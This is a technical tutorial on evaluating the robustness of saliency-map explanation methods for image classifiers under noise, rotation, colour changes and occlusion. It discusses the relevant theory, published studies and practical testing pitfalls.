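# Testing saliency maps with noise, rotation, colour shift and occlusion patches

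## What saliency maps are and why they are tested with altered images

A saliency map scores each pixel or region of an image by its importance to one prediction of an image classifier. The map is an array the same size as the image and is usually shown as a heatmap laid over it. Each score is called an attribution, and the procedure that computes the map from a trained model and an image is called an explanation method. The commonly used methods are post-hoc, meaning they work on an already trained classifier without changing it. Developers use saliency maps for debugging, and a doctor might use one to see which part of a scan led a model to its diagnosis.

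Suppose that a classifier labels a photograph "dog" and the saliency map highlights the dog's head. If we rotate the photograph by ten degrees, the classifier still labels it "dog" with about the same confidence, but the highlight moves to the grass. From the first map alone, we would think that the classifier recognises dogs by their heads, while the second would make us suspect that it relies on the grass. The classifier may really have relied on the grass once the photograph was rotated, or it may have relied on the head both times and the explanation method went wrong. The two maps alone can't settle which, but comparing them reveals a possible problem that we couldn't have seen from the original photograph and its map.

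The dog example is invented, but Tětková and Hansen (2023) found the same pattern in *Robustness of Visual Explanations to Common Data Augmentation Methods*. When they rotated photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, the classifier's confidence barely changed but the maps changed sharply.

A saliency map can be checked against a second map that the same method makes from an altered image, which is useful because there is usually no correct map to compare it with. Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, had an annotator mark the visible defects on photographs of barley grains, but they warn that such marks are a doubtful standard. A classifier may rely on features that no grain expert would use, and a correct map of those features would make no sense to the expert. A test with altered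 images requires only a view about how the map should respond to the change.

### How the methods compute a map

The simplest method is the plain gradient. A classifier gives each class a raw score before converting the scores into probabilities, and the gradient measures how fast one class's score changes as each pixel value changes slightly. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) take the absolute value of the gradient at each pixel and, for a colour image, keep the largest value across the three colour channels. They justify this by approximating the network near the given image with a linear function, whose weights show how much each input counts. Because the approximation holds only near that image, a slightly different image can have a different gradient, so some instability is to be expected.

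Input times gradient multiplies the gradient at each pixel by the pixel's value. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero.

Both methods fail where the network's response has gone flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a toy network with one input, whose output climbs from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit, although it is the only thing that could have raised the output. Their own method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline image (a reference input, often black), moves in a straight line to the real image and accumulates the gradients on the way:

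$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the network's output, $x$ is the image and $x'$ is the baseline image. In the toy network, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 along the second half. Multiplying the average gradient of one half by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in the output. The attributions always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$.

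Deconvolution and Guided Backpropagation change how the signal travels back from the class score to the pixels through the ReLUs, units that pass on positive inputs and turn negative ones into zero. An ordinary gradient gets back through a ReLU only if the unit was active when the network processed the image. Deconvolution ignores that condition and lets through only the positive part of the returning signal. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used it in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* to project a network's inner activity back onto the image. Guided Backpropagation, which Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Striving for Simplicity*, lets the signal through only if the unit was active and the returning signal is positive. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) compares the three rules. Guided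 Backpropagation gives fewer pixels high scores, and *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) attributes the sharper look of its maps to the extra condition.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts from the class score and shares it out backwards, layer by layer. Each neuron divides its share among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

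$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'} w_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

where $R$ is a neuron's share, $a_i$ the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_{ij}$ the weight from $i$ to $j$. Shrikumar and colleagues prove that in a network of ReLUs this basic rule gives exactly input times gradient, provided that the bias terms (the constants added at each neuron) go into the denominator. In practice people combine different rules for different layers, and the combinations produce visibly different maps, so "LRP" is really the name of a family.

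Grad-CAM traces the class score back to the last convolutional layer rather than to the pixels. This layer produces feature maps, which are coarse grids that each record where in the image a learned pattern occurs. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) weight each grid by the average gradient of the class score over it, add up the weighted grids and set negative values to zero. The resulting map has only 14 × 14 cells in some of the networks they used. On a photograph with a cat and a dog, the Grad-CAM map for each animal covered that animal, whereas Guided Backpropagation produced nearly the same picture for both.

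SmoothGrad adds random noise to several copies of the image, computes a gradient map for each and averages the maps. *SmoothGrad* (2017) also applies this averaging to Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation.

LIME and SHAP need no access to the inside of the network. They run it on altered versions of the input and use its outputs to estimate how much each part matters. For images, they assign one value to each segment, so dividing the image differently gives a different LIME map, as Tětková and colleagues show. SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a rule from economics for dividing a joint cost. The rule switches features on one at a time, measures how much each one changes the output, and averages these changes over all possible orders. An image of 100 × 100 pixels has 10,000 features if each pixel counts as one, and no computer could try every order, so using a few large segments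 is attractive.

Two sound methods can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero for both. Integrated Gradients credits the first input with the entire output of 1, while Shapley averaging credits each input with half. They call the preference for either answer somewhat subjective, which is another reason to compare a method's own results with each other before comparing them with another method's.

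### Robustness and faithfulness

A perturbation is a controlled change to the input image. Model robustness is how little the model's prediction changes under a perturbation. Explanation robustness is how closely the saliency map keeps to its expected behaviour under the same perturbation. The map should stay the same when the colours change (invariance) and turn with the image when it is rotated (equivariance). Faithfulness, a separate property, is how well the map reflects what the model used, whether or not the map looks sensible to a person.

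An explanation method that ignored both the model and the image and always returned the same map, a round bright patch in the middle, would have perfect explanation robustness. Noise and colour changes would not alter the map, and if the photograph were rotated about its centre, the patch would still be where it should be. The map might even look plausible, since photographers tend to put their subject in the middle. But it would be worthless, because a classifier with random weights would get the same map.

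A test of faithfulness may expose this. *Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes one such test, called fidelity. It measures the correlation, across many equal-sized sets of pixels, between the sum of a set's attributions and the fall in the class score when those pixels are replaced with baseline values. If the constant map has the same value at every pixel, every set has the same sum and the correlation is undefined. The round patch can do better only to the extent that the classifier's evidence lies in the middle of the picture. Real methods can have the same problem. Tětková and Hansen found that Guided Backpropagation was among the most stable methods but weak on faithfulness.

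A faithful map may also have to be unstable. *ExSum* (2022) illustrates this with a decision tree, a model that sorts inputs by a sequence of yes-or-no questions. Two inputs differ only in the second feature, which is 2.99 in one and 3.01 in the other, and the tree's first question separates them. The model probably uses different features for each input after that, so a correct explanation has to change abruptly too. In the dog example, a map that shifted to the grass would be correct if the classifier had also switched to relying on the grass.

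Tests therefore need to measure the model's robustness as well as the map's. Kiourti and colleagues object that much of the earlier work counts two images as similar because they look similar, when the model may treat them quite differently. For one example image, random noise of at most 0.05 per pixel made the model misclassify about half of the noisy copies, and noise of at most 0.06 made it misclassify 85%. If the map changes on a misclassified copy, that is no evidence against the explanation method. Kiourti and colleagues therefore compare maps only between images that are close to each other and also receive nearly the same raw score for the predicted class. This seems right for judging an explanation method, but someone deciding whether to rely on the classifier and its maps together will also care about the cases this comparison leaves out.

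### Where the tests come from

One early measure of the problem comes from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, who proposed that similar inputs should receive similar explanations and turned the demand into a number. Write $g(x)$ for the saliency map of image $x$. Their score is the largest change in the map, relative to the change in the image, that a search can find within a small distance of $x$:

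$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{x' \text{ near } x} \frac{\lVert g(x) - g(x') \rVert}{\lVert x - x' \rVert}$$

A low score means the method is stable. The constant map scores zero, the best possible result. They set no target that every method should reach, and use the score only to compare methods.

In one experiment they added Gaussian noise, small random changes to every pixel, to a handwritten digit. The probability of the predicted class hardly changed, but the maps changed considerably, especially those from LIME and from occlusion, which measures importance by covering parts of the image. In another they searched for a slightly altered version of a photograph of a bull mastiff whose map differed as much as possible from the original's. The classifier gave the right breed a probability of 0.7308 for one version and 0.7307 for the other, and a person could hardly tell the two apart, but their gradient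 maps were strikingly different. A year earlier, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) had reported in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* that a map can change substantially while the image looks the same and keeps its predicted label. This is a concern for a doctor who uses the map to decide where to take a biopsy.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also asked how stable a saliency map should be when the model itself is erratic. If the map is used to debug the model, they think it is reasonable to include the background noise that the model picks up. If it is also used to understand the object in the picture, they think it should show only the features the model relies on consistently, which may require the map to be even more robust than the model.

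The rotations and colour changes in later tests come instead from data augmentation, which means training a classifier on altered copies of its images as well as the originals, with the labels unchanged. Zeiler and Fergus enlarged their training set with crops and mirror images, and Springenberg and colleagues used mirror images and shifts of up to five pixels. Keeping the labels unchanged assumes that the alteration doesn't affect the correct answer for the task, for example that a mirrored dog is still a dog.

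Researchers soon applied the same operations after training. Simonyan and colleagues averaged each saliency map over ten cropped and mirrored versions of the image, as people already did with predictions, so altered images were used to produce maps before anyone used them to test maps. Zeiler and Fergus shifted, scaled and rotated five images to see how a trained network responded. Its output was stable under shifts and scalings but generally not under rotation, unless the object had rotational symmetry. Tětková and Hansen extended this test from the model to the maps, and changed brightness, hue and saturation as well as geometry. They left out any change that would alter the correct label, and limited each one to a range over which classification performance fell by about 10%.

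Tětková and Hansen consider instability under ordinary changes more worrying than deliberate attacks, because ordinary changes are everywhere and "happen spontaneously". A camera may hang slightly crooked, or the light may fade in the afternoon, without anyone attacking the system.

The worst-case score instead shows whether any nearby image has a very different map. A single such image is enough to produce a poor score, even if no camera would ever produce that image, so a poor score doesn't show how often a user would meet the problem. The bull mastiff is evidence of this kind, but the noisy digit is not, because nobody selected the noise for its effect. A good score is also less reassuring than it sounds, because it covers only a small distance around the image. Rotating a photograph by ten degrees changes the values of a great many pixels at once, which can easily take it outside that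 distance, so finding out how a map responds to rotation requires rotating the image and checking the new map.

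## What the map should do under each kind of change

Before altering an image, a tester should write down what the map ought to do, because almost any result is easy to explain afterwards. Tětková and Hansen decided in advance that the map should stay the same (invariance) when they altered brightness, hue or saturation, and should transform with the picture (equivariance) when they rotated, shifted or rescaled it.

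Write $e(x)$ for the saliency map of image $x$. For a colour change $c$ and a rotation $R$, the expectations are

$$e(c(x)) = e(x) \qquad\text{and}\qquad e(Rx) = R\,e(x).$$

The equation on the left is invariance and the one on the right is equivariance. *Measuring the Impact of Rotation Equivariance on Aerial Object Detection* (2025) treats invariance as a special case of equivariance in which the output stays the same when the input changes. In *COSE*, Daroya, Sun and Maji (2023) expect invariance under changes of colour and equivariance under changes of geometry. For rotation, they turn the new map back and compare it with the original.

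Mild noise belongs with the colour changes, but only as a rule of thumb. No useful classifier is exactly invariant to every small noise pattern, because many small steps can turn any image into any other, and the classifier would then give every image the same output. A nearly constant output can also have a large gradient. For example, a ripple in the class score with an amplitude of 0.001, repeating every 0.001 of pixel value, hardly affects the score, but its slope reaches about 6.

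Occlusion fits neither equation, so it needs its own rule. Covering the dog's head removes evidence and should change the map, but covering a patch of empty sky may not matter.

### Rotation and the gradient

For a gradient map, the expectation about rotation is a theorem if the classifier is exactly invariant. Treat the image as one long column of pixel values and the rotation as a matrix $R$ that multiplies it, and let $f$ be the score of one class. Suppose that $f(Rx) = f(x)$ for every image $x$. The two sides are then the same function of $x$ and must have the same gradient. By the chain rule, the gradient of the left side is $R^\top \nabla f(Rx)$, where $R^\top$ is $R$ with its rows and columns swapped. This gives

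$$R^\top \nabla f(Rx) = \nabla f(x).$$

If $R$ is orthogonal, which means that $R^\top$ undoes $R$, multiplying both sides by $R$ leaves

$$\nabla f(Rx) = R\,\nabla f(x).$$

The gradient at the rotated image is the rotated gradient.

A quarter turn satisfies the condition exactly. It moves pixels without changing their values, so $R$ is a permutation matrix, with a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. Permutation matrices are always orthogonal. Mirror images and whole-pixel shifts that wrap around at the edges satisfy the condition for the same reason.

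The matrix for an 18-degree rotation is not orthogonal. Most new pixels fall between old ones, so the software has to interpolate, typically by taking a weighted average of the four nearest pixels. The weights in each of these rows of the matrix are positive fractions that add up to 1, so their squares add up to less than 1, whereas orthogonality requires the squares to add up to exactly 1. For example, the squares of four weights of ¼ add up to only ¼. The rotation also pushes about 11.5% of a square image out of the frame. Two images that differ only in those lost corners look identical after the rotation, so a classifier that was exactly invariant to it would have to ignore the corners.

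The angle of rotation also affects the features inside a network. *GMR-Conv* (2025) introduces a type of convolution meant to respond in the same way at every orientation. The researchers rotated one image by 12 angles, extracted feature maps from an early layer and turned each map upright again. They looked only at a central circle, because padding affects the borders. Their network's feature maps followed a strict pattern that repeated every 90 degrees, as one would expect if quarter turns are exact and the turns between them are not. The features of an ordinary convolutional network changed with the angle.

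A quarter turn rotates the image exactly, without interpolation, but the classifier is probably far from invariant to it. *Measuring the Impact of Rotation Equivariance on Aerial Object Detection* points out that ordinary convolutional networks are equivariant to shifts but not to rotations, and a classifier trained on upright dogs has little reason to treat a sideways dog the same way. A turn of a few degrees usually preserves the prediction, but interpolation makes the comparison less exact. This trade-off matters less for aerial photographs and tissue slides, which have no natural upright position, so a quarter turn produces an equally ordinary image.

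### Scores and the choice of baseline

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, turn the expectations into scores. They start from a classifier that is invariant under a group $\mathcal{G}$ of transformations, for example the turns by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. They then average a similarity $s$ over the group:

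$$\text{Inv}_{\mathcal{G}}(e,x) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{R \in \mathcal{G}} s\big(e(Rx),\, e(x)\big)$$

$$\text{Equiv}_{\mathcal{G}}(e,x) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{R \in \mathcal{G}} s\big(e(Rx),\, R\,e(x)\big)$$

Here $|\mathcal{G}|$ is the number of transformations. For saliency maps, $s$ is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the maps differ at most in overall strength and 0 when they highlight entirely different pixels. If the group is too large, an average over a random sample of it replaces the full average.

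Suppose the map is a 2 × 2 grid of pixels with one bright pixel in the top left corner. If the bright pixel turns with the image, the equivariance score is 1 and the invariance score is ¼, because only the turn by 0 degrees leaves the pixel in place. If the bright pixel stays in the top left corner as the image turns, the two scores are swapped. A tester who chose the score after seeing the results could therefore make either map look perfect or poor. Crabbé and van der Schaar use the equivariance score for saliency maps under rotation.

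They also prove that a large family of methods, including Integrated Gradients and input times gradient, is equivariant whenever the classifier is invariant and the transformation permutes the pixels and leaves the baseline image unchanged. The proof follows the formula for Integrated Gradients, which multiplies the difference between image and baseline by the accumulated gradients. If a rotation $R$ leaves the baseline $x'$ unchanged, then $Rx - x' = R(x - x')$, so the difference rotates with the image. Every point on the path from baseline to image also rotates, and by the theorem above, so do the gradients along it.

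The last step multiplies two rotated arrays pixel by pixel, and orthogonality is no longer enough for this step. For example, two neighbouring pixels might have differences of 0 and 2 and gradients of 2 and 0, so both products are 0. If the transformation averages the two pixels, the difference and the gradient both become 1, and so does their product, although there was no attribution to average. A permutation never mixes pixels, so multiplying before or after the rotation gives the same answer. The same two conditions are sufficient for methods that replace one pixel at a time with its baseline value and record the fall in the score.

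Quarter turns leave an all-black baseline unchanged, as they do any other uniform colour. An 18-degree turn that fills the empty corners with black would change a grey baseline, and even the black one would give no guarantee because of the interpolation. A fixed photograph changes even under a quarter turn. A baseline made by blurring the image evenly in all directions also changes, but it turns along with the image, so the same proof holds. The condition that the baseline stay unchanged is therefore sufficient but not necessary.

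Crabbé and van der Schaar recommend using a baseline that the transformations leave unchanged. They tested this on 500 pictures of clothing, with a network that was exactly invariant to wrap-around shifts. Gradient SHAP, which measures importance against random baseline images, was not equivariant. In one example, the map changed clearly after the shift even though the network gave the T-shirt exactly the same probability, so the network did not cause the change.

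The proof does not cover Grad-CAM, which uses feature maps from inside the network. Two networks can give the same output for every image and still have different feature maps, so we cannot infer how the Grad-CAM map will change from the invariance of the output alone.

### Brightness, contrast and hue

Suppose that a change of brightness and contrast turns every pixel value $x_i$ into $ax_i + b$, with $a$ greater than zero. Some classifiers are exactly invariant to this. A network that begins by subtracting the image's mean and dividing by its standard deviation removes both $a$ and $b$, except when the image is a single flat tone and has no contrast to divide by. If $f(ax+b) = f(x)$ for every such $x$, differentiating both sides gives

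$$\nabla f(ax+b) = \frac{1}{a}\,\nabla f(x).$$

The gradient's values all grow or shrink by the same factor, so its direction stays the same and the cosine similarity is 1. A heatmap scaled to its own maximum looks the same as before.

Input times gradient is less fortunate. Writing $\odot$ for multiplication pixel by pixel, the map of the altered image is

$$(ax+b)\odot\frac{1}{a}\nabla f(x) = x\odot\nabla f(x) + \frac{b}{a}\nabla f(x).$$

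When attribution is pixel value times gradient, brightening an image by $b$ adds $b$ times the gradient to each pixel's attribution. This can change which pixel seems more important. A pixel with value 0.1 and gradient 3 has an attribution of 0.3, while one with value 0.5 and gradient 1 has 0.5, so the second seems more important. Brightening the image by 0.2 changes the attributions to 0.9 and 0.7, so the first now seems more important, even though the classifier's output and gradient are the same. If only the contrast changes, $b$ is zero and the extra term disappears.

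Integrated Gradients gives the same map if the baseline goes through the same change as the image. The distance between the image and the baseline grows by a factor of $a$ and the gradients shrink by the same factor, so the two effects cancel. If the baseline stays fixed, the map may change. The general property is called affine scale invariance, and *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) proves it for a family of methods that accumulate gradients along a path. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) illustrates it with a model that takes temperatures in Fahrenheit. Converting the model, the input and the baseline to Celsius should leave the attributions unchanged.

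Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, consider methods that follow one path from baseline to image without reversing direction in any pixel. They prove that Integrated Gradients is the only such method that has affine scale invariance and treats interchangeable inputs alike. This invariance requires the model to be adjusted along with the input and the baseline, but if a classifier is already invariant to the colour change, only the baseline has to change with the input.

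The derivation ignores the limits on pixel values. A pixel that is already almost white can't become 0.2 brighter, so the software cuts it off at white and $ax+b$ no longer describes the change. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Hypertoroidal Covering for Perfect Color Equivariance*, report a related problem in earlier networks, which treated saturation and luminance as shifts along an endless line although both have a minimum and a maximum. This produced noticeable artefacts.

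Those earlier networks treated a hue change as a rotation, which mixes each pixel's red, green and blue values. If the classifier is invariant to this change, the same derivation as for image rotation shows that the gradient's three channels mix too. Half a turn of hue changes a gradient of (1, 0, 0), entirely in the red channel, to (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔). Simonyan and colleagues' rule of keeping the largest absolute value across channels would lower this pixel's attribution from 1 to ⅔. A pixel with equal gradients in all three channels would keep its attribution, so the relative importance of the two pixels would change.

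Whether the map passes therefore depends on how the tester combines the channels. The length of the gradient vector, for instance, stays at 1. Input times gradient is also exactly unchanged if its values are summed over the three channels, because the pixel's colour and its gradient rotate together, which preserves the sum of their products. The same method failed under a simple brightening, even though brightening looks like a much smaller change.

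### One classifier, two encodings

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, isolated the effect of a shift in pixel values by building two networks that do the same thing. They trained the first on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 for black to 1 for white. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel, so that black became −1 and white 0, and made a second network to match the shifted images.

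Each neuron in the first layer computes a weighted sum $w^\top x + \beta$, where $\beta$ is a constant called the bias. If every image shifts by $m$, replacing $\beta$ with $\beta - w^\top m$ cancels the shift:

$$w^\top(x+m) + (\beta - w^\top m) = w^\top x + \beta.$$

Everything after this point is identical in the two networks. They have the same weights and gradients, and give the same output for each digit. Both classified 98.3% of the digits correctly. Any difference between their maps must come from the explanation method.

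Gradient maps and Guided Backpropagation each necessarily gave the same result for both networks, because both methods depend here only on weights and activations that the networks share. The matching results are therefore not evidence that the maps are faithful.

Methods that use the input's value or a reference image had mixed results. These included deep Taylor decomposition, which measures each neuron's contribution from a reference point and is equivalent to LRP when that point is zero. Kindermans and colleagues also tried a checkered-box shift, which adds different amounts to different pixels.

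| Method and reference | Uniform shift of −1 | Checkered shift |
|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | map changes | map changes |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | map changes | map changes |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | same map | map changes |
| Deep Taylor decomposition, zero reference (LRP) | map changes | map changes |
| Deep Taylor decomposition, PatternAttribution reference | same map | same map |

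The results for input times gradient follow from the formula above with $a = 1$. In the second network, the white strokes of the digit have the value 0, so their attribution is 0 regardless of their gradient. The black background has the value −1, so its attribution is the negative of its gradient. Under the checkered shift, the extra term is the checkered pattern multiplied by the gradient, which is why the boxes appeared in the maps.

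A baseline of zero is a black image for the first network and a white image for the second. Kindermans and colleagues defined the black baseline as an image filled with the lowest pixel value in the data, so it moved from 0 to −1 along with the digits, and the distances between them stayed the same. This baseline fails under the checkered shift because a uniform image can't match a patterned shift. By affine scale invariance, shifting the baseline by the same checkered pattern would have restored the original map.

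PatternAttribution chooses its reference point from how pixel values and outputs vary together across the data. Adding a constant to every image doesn't alter that variation, so the method passed both tests. Whether SmoothGrad passed depended on the method it was averaging.

These failures may not be errors. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) describes Integrated Gradients as a distance from the baseline multiplied by accumulated gradients. When the baseline goes from black to white, the distance changes and the gradients come from a different path. One map explains why the digit scores differently from a black image and the other why it scores differently from a white one, and both may be correct. I would still count this as a failure of the procedure as people use it, because someone who leaves the baseline at zero after changing the encoding is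 now comparing the input with a different image, and the heatmap doesn't show that. Kindermans and colleagues suggest normalising the data, which helps some methods with this kind of shift, but they caution that it doesn't guarantee reliable maps under every transformation.

### Whether the expectation is about the model

People expect the same explanation for a brightened photo of a dog because they see the same dog, but a model may reason differently about inputs that look alike to us. Kiourti and colleagues make this point, as do Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, whose objection concerns text classifiers but also applies to images. Ju, Zhang and colleagues add that an unchanged label is weak evidence of unchanged reasoning, since with only two classes even completely random reasoning would give the same label half the time.

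Ju and colleagues list Kindermans and colleagues among the researchers who judge methods by consistency, but the objection doesn't apply to the experiment with two encodings. From the first layer onwards, the networks perform the same computation on the same numbers, so there is no change in reasoning for the map to show. The objection also mostly doesn't apply to Crabbé and van der Schaar's exactly invariant networks. These satisfy $f(Rx) = f(x)$ for every image, which is a much stronger condition than giving one pair of images the same label, and it determines how the gradient must behave regardless of what a person expects. A critic could reply that the network might use different internal units for each orientation. That matters for a method meant to describe the network's internal workings, but not for one that describes how the output depends on the pixels.

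Matching scores on a single pair of images don't support the theorem, even if they agree to many decimal places. Two images can have the same score but quite different gradients, just as two points at the same height on a hillside can have different slopes. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* that a model may keep its predicted class after a flip or a rotation but rely on a different region, as in the dog example.

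The reply to Ju and colleagues therefore depends on the classifier being invariant, and ordinary classifiers often are not. Yang and colleagues note that conventional networks perform considerably worse when the colours of the images change. *DAVE* (2026), which proposes an explanation method for vision transformers, requires equivariance only for small spatial changes, under which predictions are approximately invariant. Daroya and colleagues train their classifiers on the kinds of change used in the test, and expect a matching map only where the predicted class stays the same. These restrictions make the expectation more reasonable but do not prove that it must hold.

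Daroya and colleagues also expect the map to change when the predicted class changes, but a nearly identical map could be right when the probabilities barely move. For example, if two classes have probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 and a slight brightening reverses them, the classifier may be using nearly the same evidence as before.

If a classifier is almost invariant, Crabbé and van der Schaar expect a faithful map to have an equivariance score that is high but below 1. In their experiments, though, equivariance sometimes fell sharply when the classifier became only slightly less invariant.

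## Applying noise, colour shifts and rotation: strength, order and controls

Ordinary classifiers are at best nearly invariant, so a test has to track the prediction and the map together as the change gets stronger. The procedure is the same for noise, colour and rotation:

1. Choose the images.
2. For each image, record the classifier's probability for one class and compute the saliency map for that class.
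3. Alter the image in a series of steps, from no change to the strongest setting.
4. At each step, recompute the probability and the map for the same class.
5. If the change moved the pixels, turn or shift one map to match the other and discard the pixels that appear in only one of the images.
6. Compare each new map and each new probability with the originals.

Tětková and Hansen increased the strength of the change in evenly spaced steps on 500 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs. This produces one curve for the prediction and one for the saliency map, showing how strong the change has to be before each begins to fail.

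A step with no change is worth including because an image that goes through the whole pipeline with a rotation of 0 degrees should come out with its original map. If it doesn't, the code may contain a mistake, or the explanation method may be random. SmoothGrad and LIME both draw random samples, so two runs on the same photograph can produce different maps, which limits how stable their maps can look in any test.

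### Which class and which images

Suppose a photograph shows a dog and a cat, and a little noise changes the prediction from "dog" to "cat". The saliency map for the predicted class may then move from one animal to the other, even if the evidence for both has hardly changed. Computing the map for "dog" both times avoids this. Computing it for the new prediction is useful for checking what a user would see, because a deployed system normally shows the map for whatever class it predicts.

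Most studies keep only the images that the classifier got right before the change. One of Tětková and Hansen's networks got 391 of the 500 right. *Beyond Accuracy* (Kanamugire and Djoumessi, 2026) tested malaria classifiers on 50 correctly classified blood cells per class. For such images the predicted class is also the true class, so the tester doesn't have to choose between them. The probability of that class also starts high enough to show a drop. A classifier that gave the true class only 3% would look robust because that probability could barely fall.

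This rule leaves out the classifier's mistakes, which a developer may most want to inspect with a map. It also makes accuracy start at 100%. The classifier got some of the chosen images right only by a small margin, and almost any change will make it misclassify a few of them, so a small fall in accuracy doesn't prove that the change was harmful.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues altered every test image instead. One of their networks classified 91% of skin images correctly before they added speckle noise and 73% afterwards, so the network's prediction changed for at least 18% of the images. An average over all the maps can't show how much of the change in the maps came from those images. Daroya and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring pairs with changed predictions separately from pairs with unchanged ones.

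Software defaults may determine whether cases with changed predictions count towards a score, without the tester noticing. Quantus, an open-source toolkit for evaluating explanations, includes these cases in its Max-Sensitivity score by default. *Tutorial Handle Changes In Predictions*, from Quantus, describes an option to return no value for them, which is available for all the toolkit's robustness scores.

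An unchanged label is still a loose criterion, since the probability may have fallen from 0.99 to 0.51. Kiourti and colleagues compare raw scores instead, and allow a difference of up to 5.0 in an example with handwritten digits. If the other classes' scores stay the same, a difference of 5 multiplies or divides the odds of the class by about 148. Whether that counts as close depends on how large the network's raw scores usually are, so a threshold from one network shouldn't be copied to another.

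### Noise

Gaussian noise adds a random value to each pixel, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. The curve's standard deviation, σ, sets the strength. Salt-and-pepper noise turns a random fraction of the pixels white or black. Speckle noise changes each pixel by a random amount proportional to its value, so bright tissue becomes grainy while a black background stays black.

The choice of noise should depend on how the images are made. *MedMNIST-C* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2024) follows this principle in its collection of corrupted medical images. It adds speckle noise to breast ultrasound, where scattered sound waves cause it. It applies four kinds of noise to chest X-rays and none to pathology slides.

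Noise can push a pixel value past the limits of black and white. The *GaussianNoise* function in PyTorch, a deep learning library, takes values between 0 and 1 and by default clips its output to that range. According to PyTorch's documentation, images stored as whole numbers from 0 to 255 may overflow without clipping. For example, adding 20 to a nearly white 250 gives 270, which wraps around to 14, or nearly black.

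Clipping also lowers the image's contrast when the noise is strong, because white pixels can only get darker and black pixels can only get lighter. With σ = 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, white pixels end up at about 0.8 on average and black ones at about 0.2. A saliency map may therefore change partly because of the lost contrast.

The tester also has to know the scale on which σ is measured. Classifiers usually receive a normalised image, which the software produces by subtracting an average value from each pixel and dividing by a standard deviation, about 0.225 for ImageNet. Noise with σ = 0.1 amounts to 10% of the range from black to white if the tester adds it before normalisation, but only about 2.3% if the tester adds it afterwards. Clipping a normalised image to values between 0 and 1 would be a worse mistake, because it erases all differences between pixels darker than average. The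 safe order is to add noise on the 0-to-1 scale, clip, and then normalise.

Kanamugire and Djoumessi normalise with the ImageNet values and use σ up to 0.50, but don't state the scale of σ. Their strongest noise could be half of the range from black to white or about a ninth of it, which matters for repeating the test or comparing it with another.

Two noise patterns of the same strength can affect a map differently, so a test with one noisy copy is weak evidence of how stable the map is for a single image. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) defines stability through the expected change in the map, which a tester can estimate by averaging over several random draws of noise. Averaging ten draws reduces the random error to about a third of the error from one draw. A claim about one patient's scan needs many draws, but one draw per image may be enough for an average over hundreds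 of images, because much of the error cancels out.

The tester should compute a score for each random draw and then average the scores. Averaging the maps first, as SmoothGrad does, would smooth away the instability under test. The Max-Sensitivity score in Quantus uses 200 draws by default and reports the largest change. The largest change in 200 draws will usually exceed the largest in 10, so the score means little unless the number of draws is reported with it. When comparing explanation methods, it also helps to test them all on the same noisy copies, so that none gets an easier set by chance.

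### Brightness, contrast, hue and saturation

Software can brighten an image by adding a constant or by multiplying. Tětková and Hansen added up to 95 on a scale from 0 to 255, while Di Salvo and colleagues give the example of an intensity setting that rises from 1.1 to 1.9. Adding 95 turns black into dark grey, but multiplication leaves black unchanged. Both methods push bright pixels to the upper limit. Adding 95 to all three colour channels turns every value above 160 into 255, which erases any detail among those values. If the map changes there, the change may be correct, since the classifier has lost the same detail.

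Raising the contrast pushes dark and bright pixel values towards their limits, where they may be clipped. Lowering it moves the values closer together and doesn't normally cause clipping, so it is the cleaner test, though rounding can still merge neighbouring values if the drop is severe.

Tětková and Hansen used imgaug, a library for altering images, whose brightness function picks one of six colour systems at random by default. In HSV, for example, brightness is the largest of the red, green and blue values. Pure blue, (0, 0, 255), is already at the maximum, so adding 95 to its brightness has no effect. In HLS, brightness is the midpoint between the largest and smallest values, and the same addition gives a pale blue of about (190, 190, 255). A tester who wants a graded series should fix the colour system, or neighbouring steps may differ in colour system as well as strength.

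Hue is an angle on the colour wheel, but imgaug takes it as a number from −255 to 255. Tětková and Hansen's hue range of ±30 is therefore about ±42 degrees on the wheel, enough to move pure red more than two-thirds of the way to yellow. Reading the 30 as degrees and using it in another library would make the test milder.

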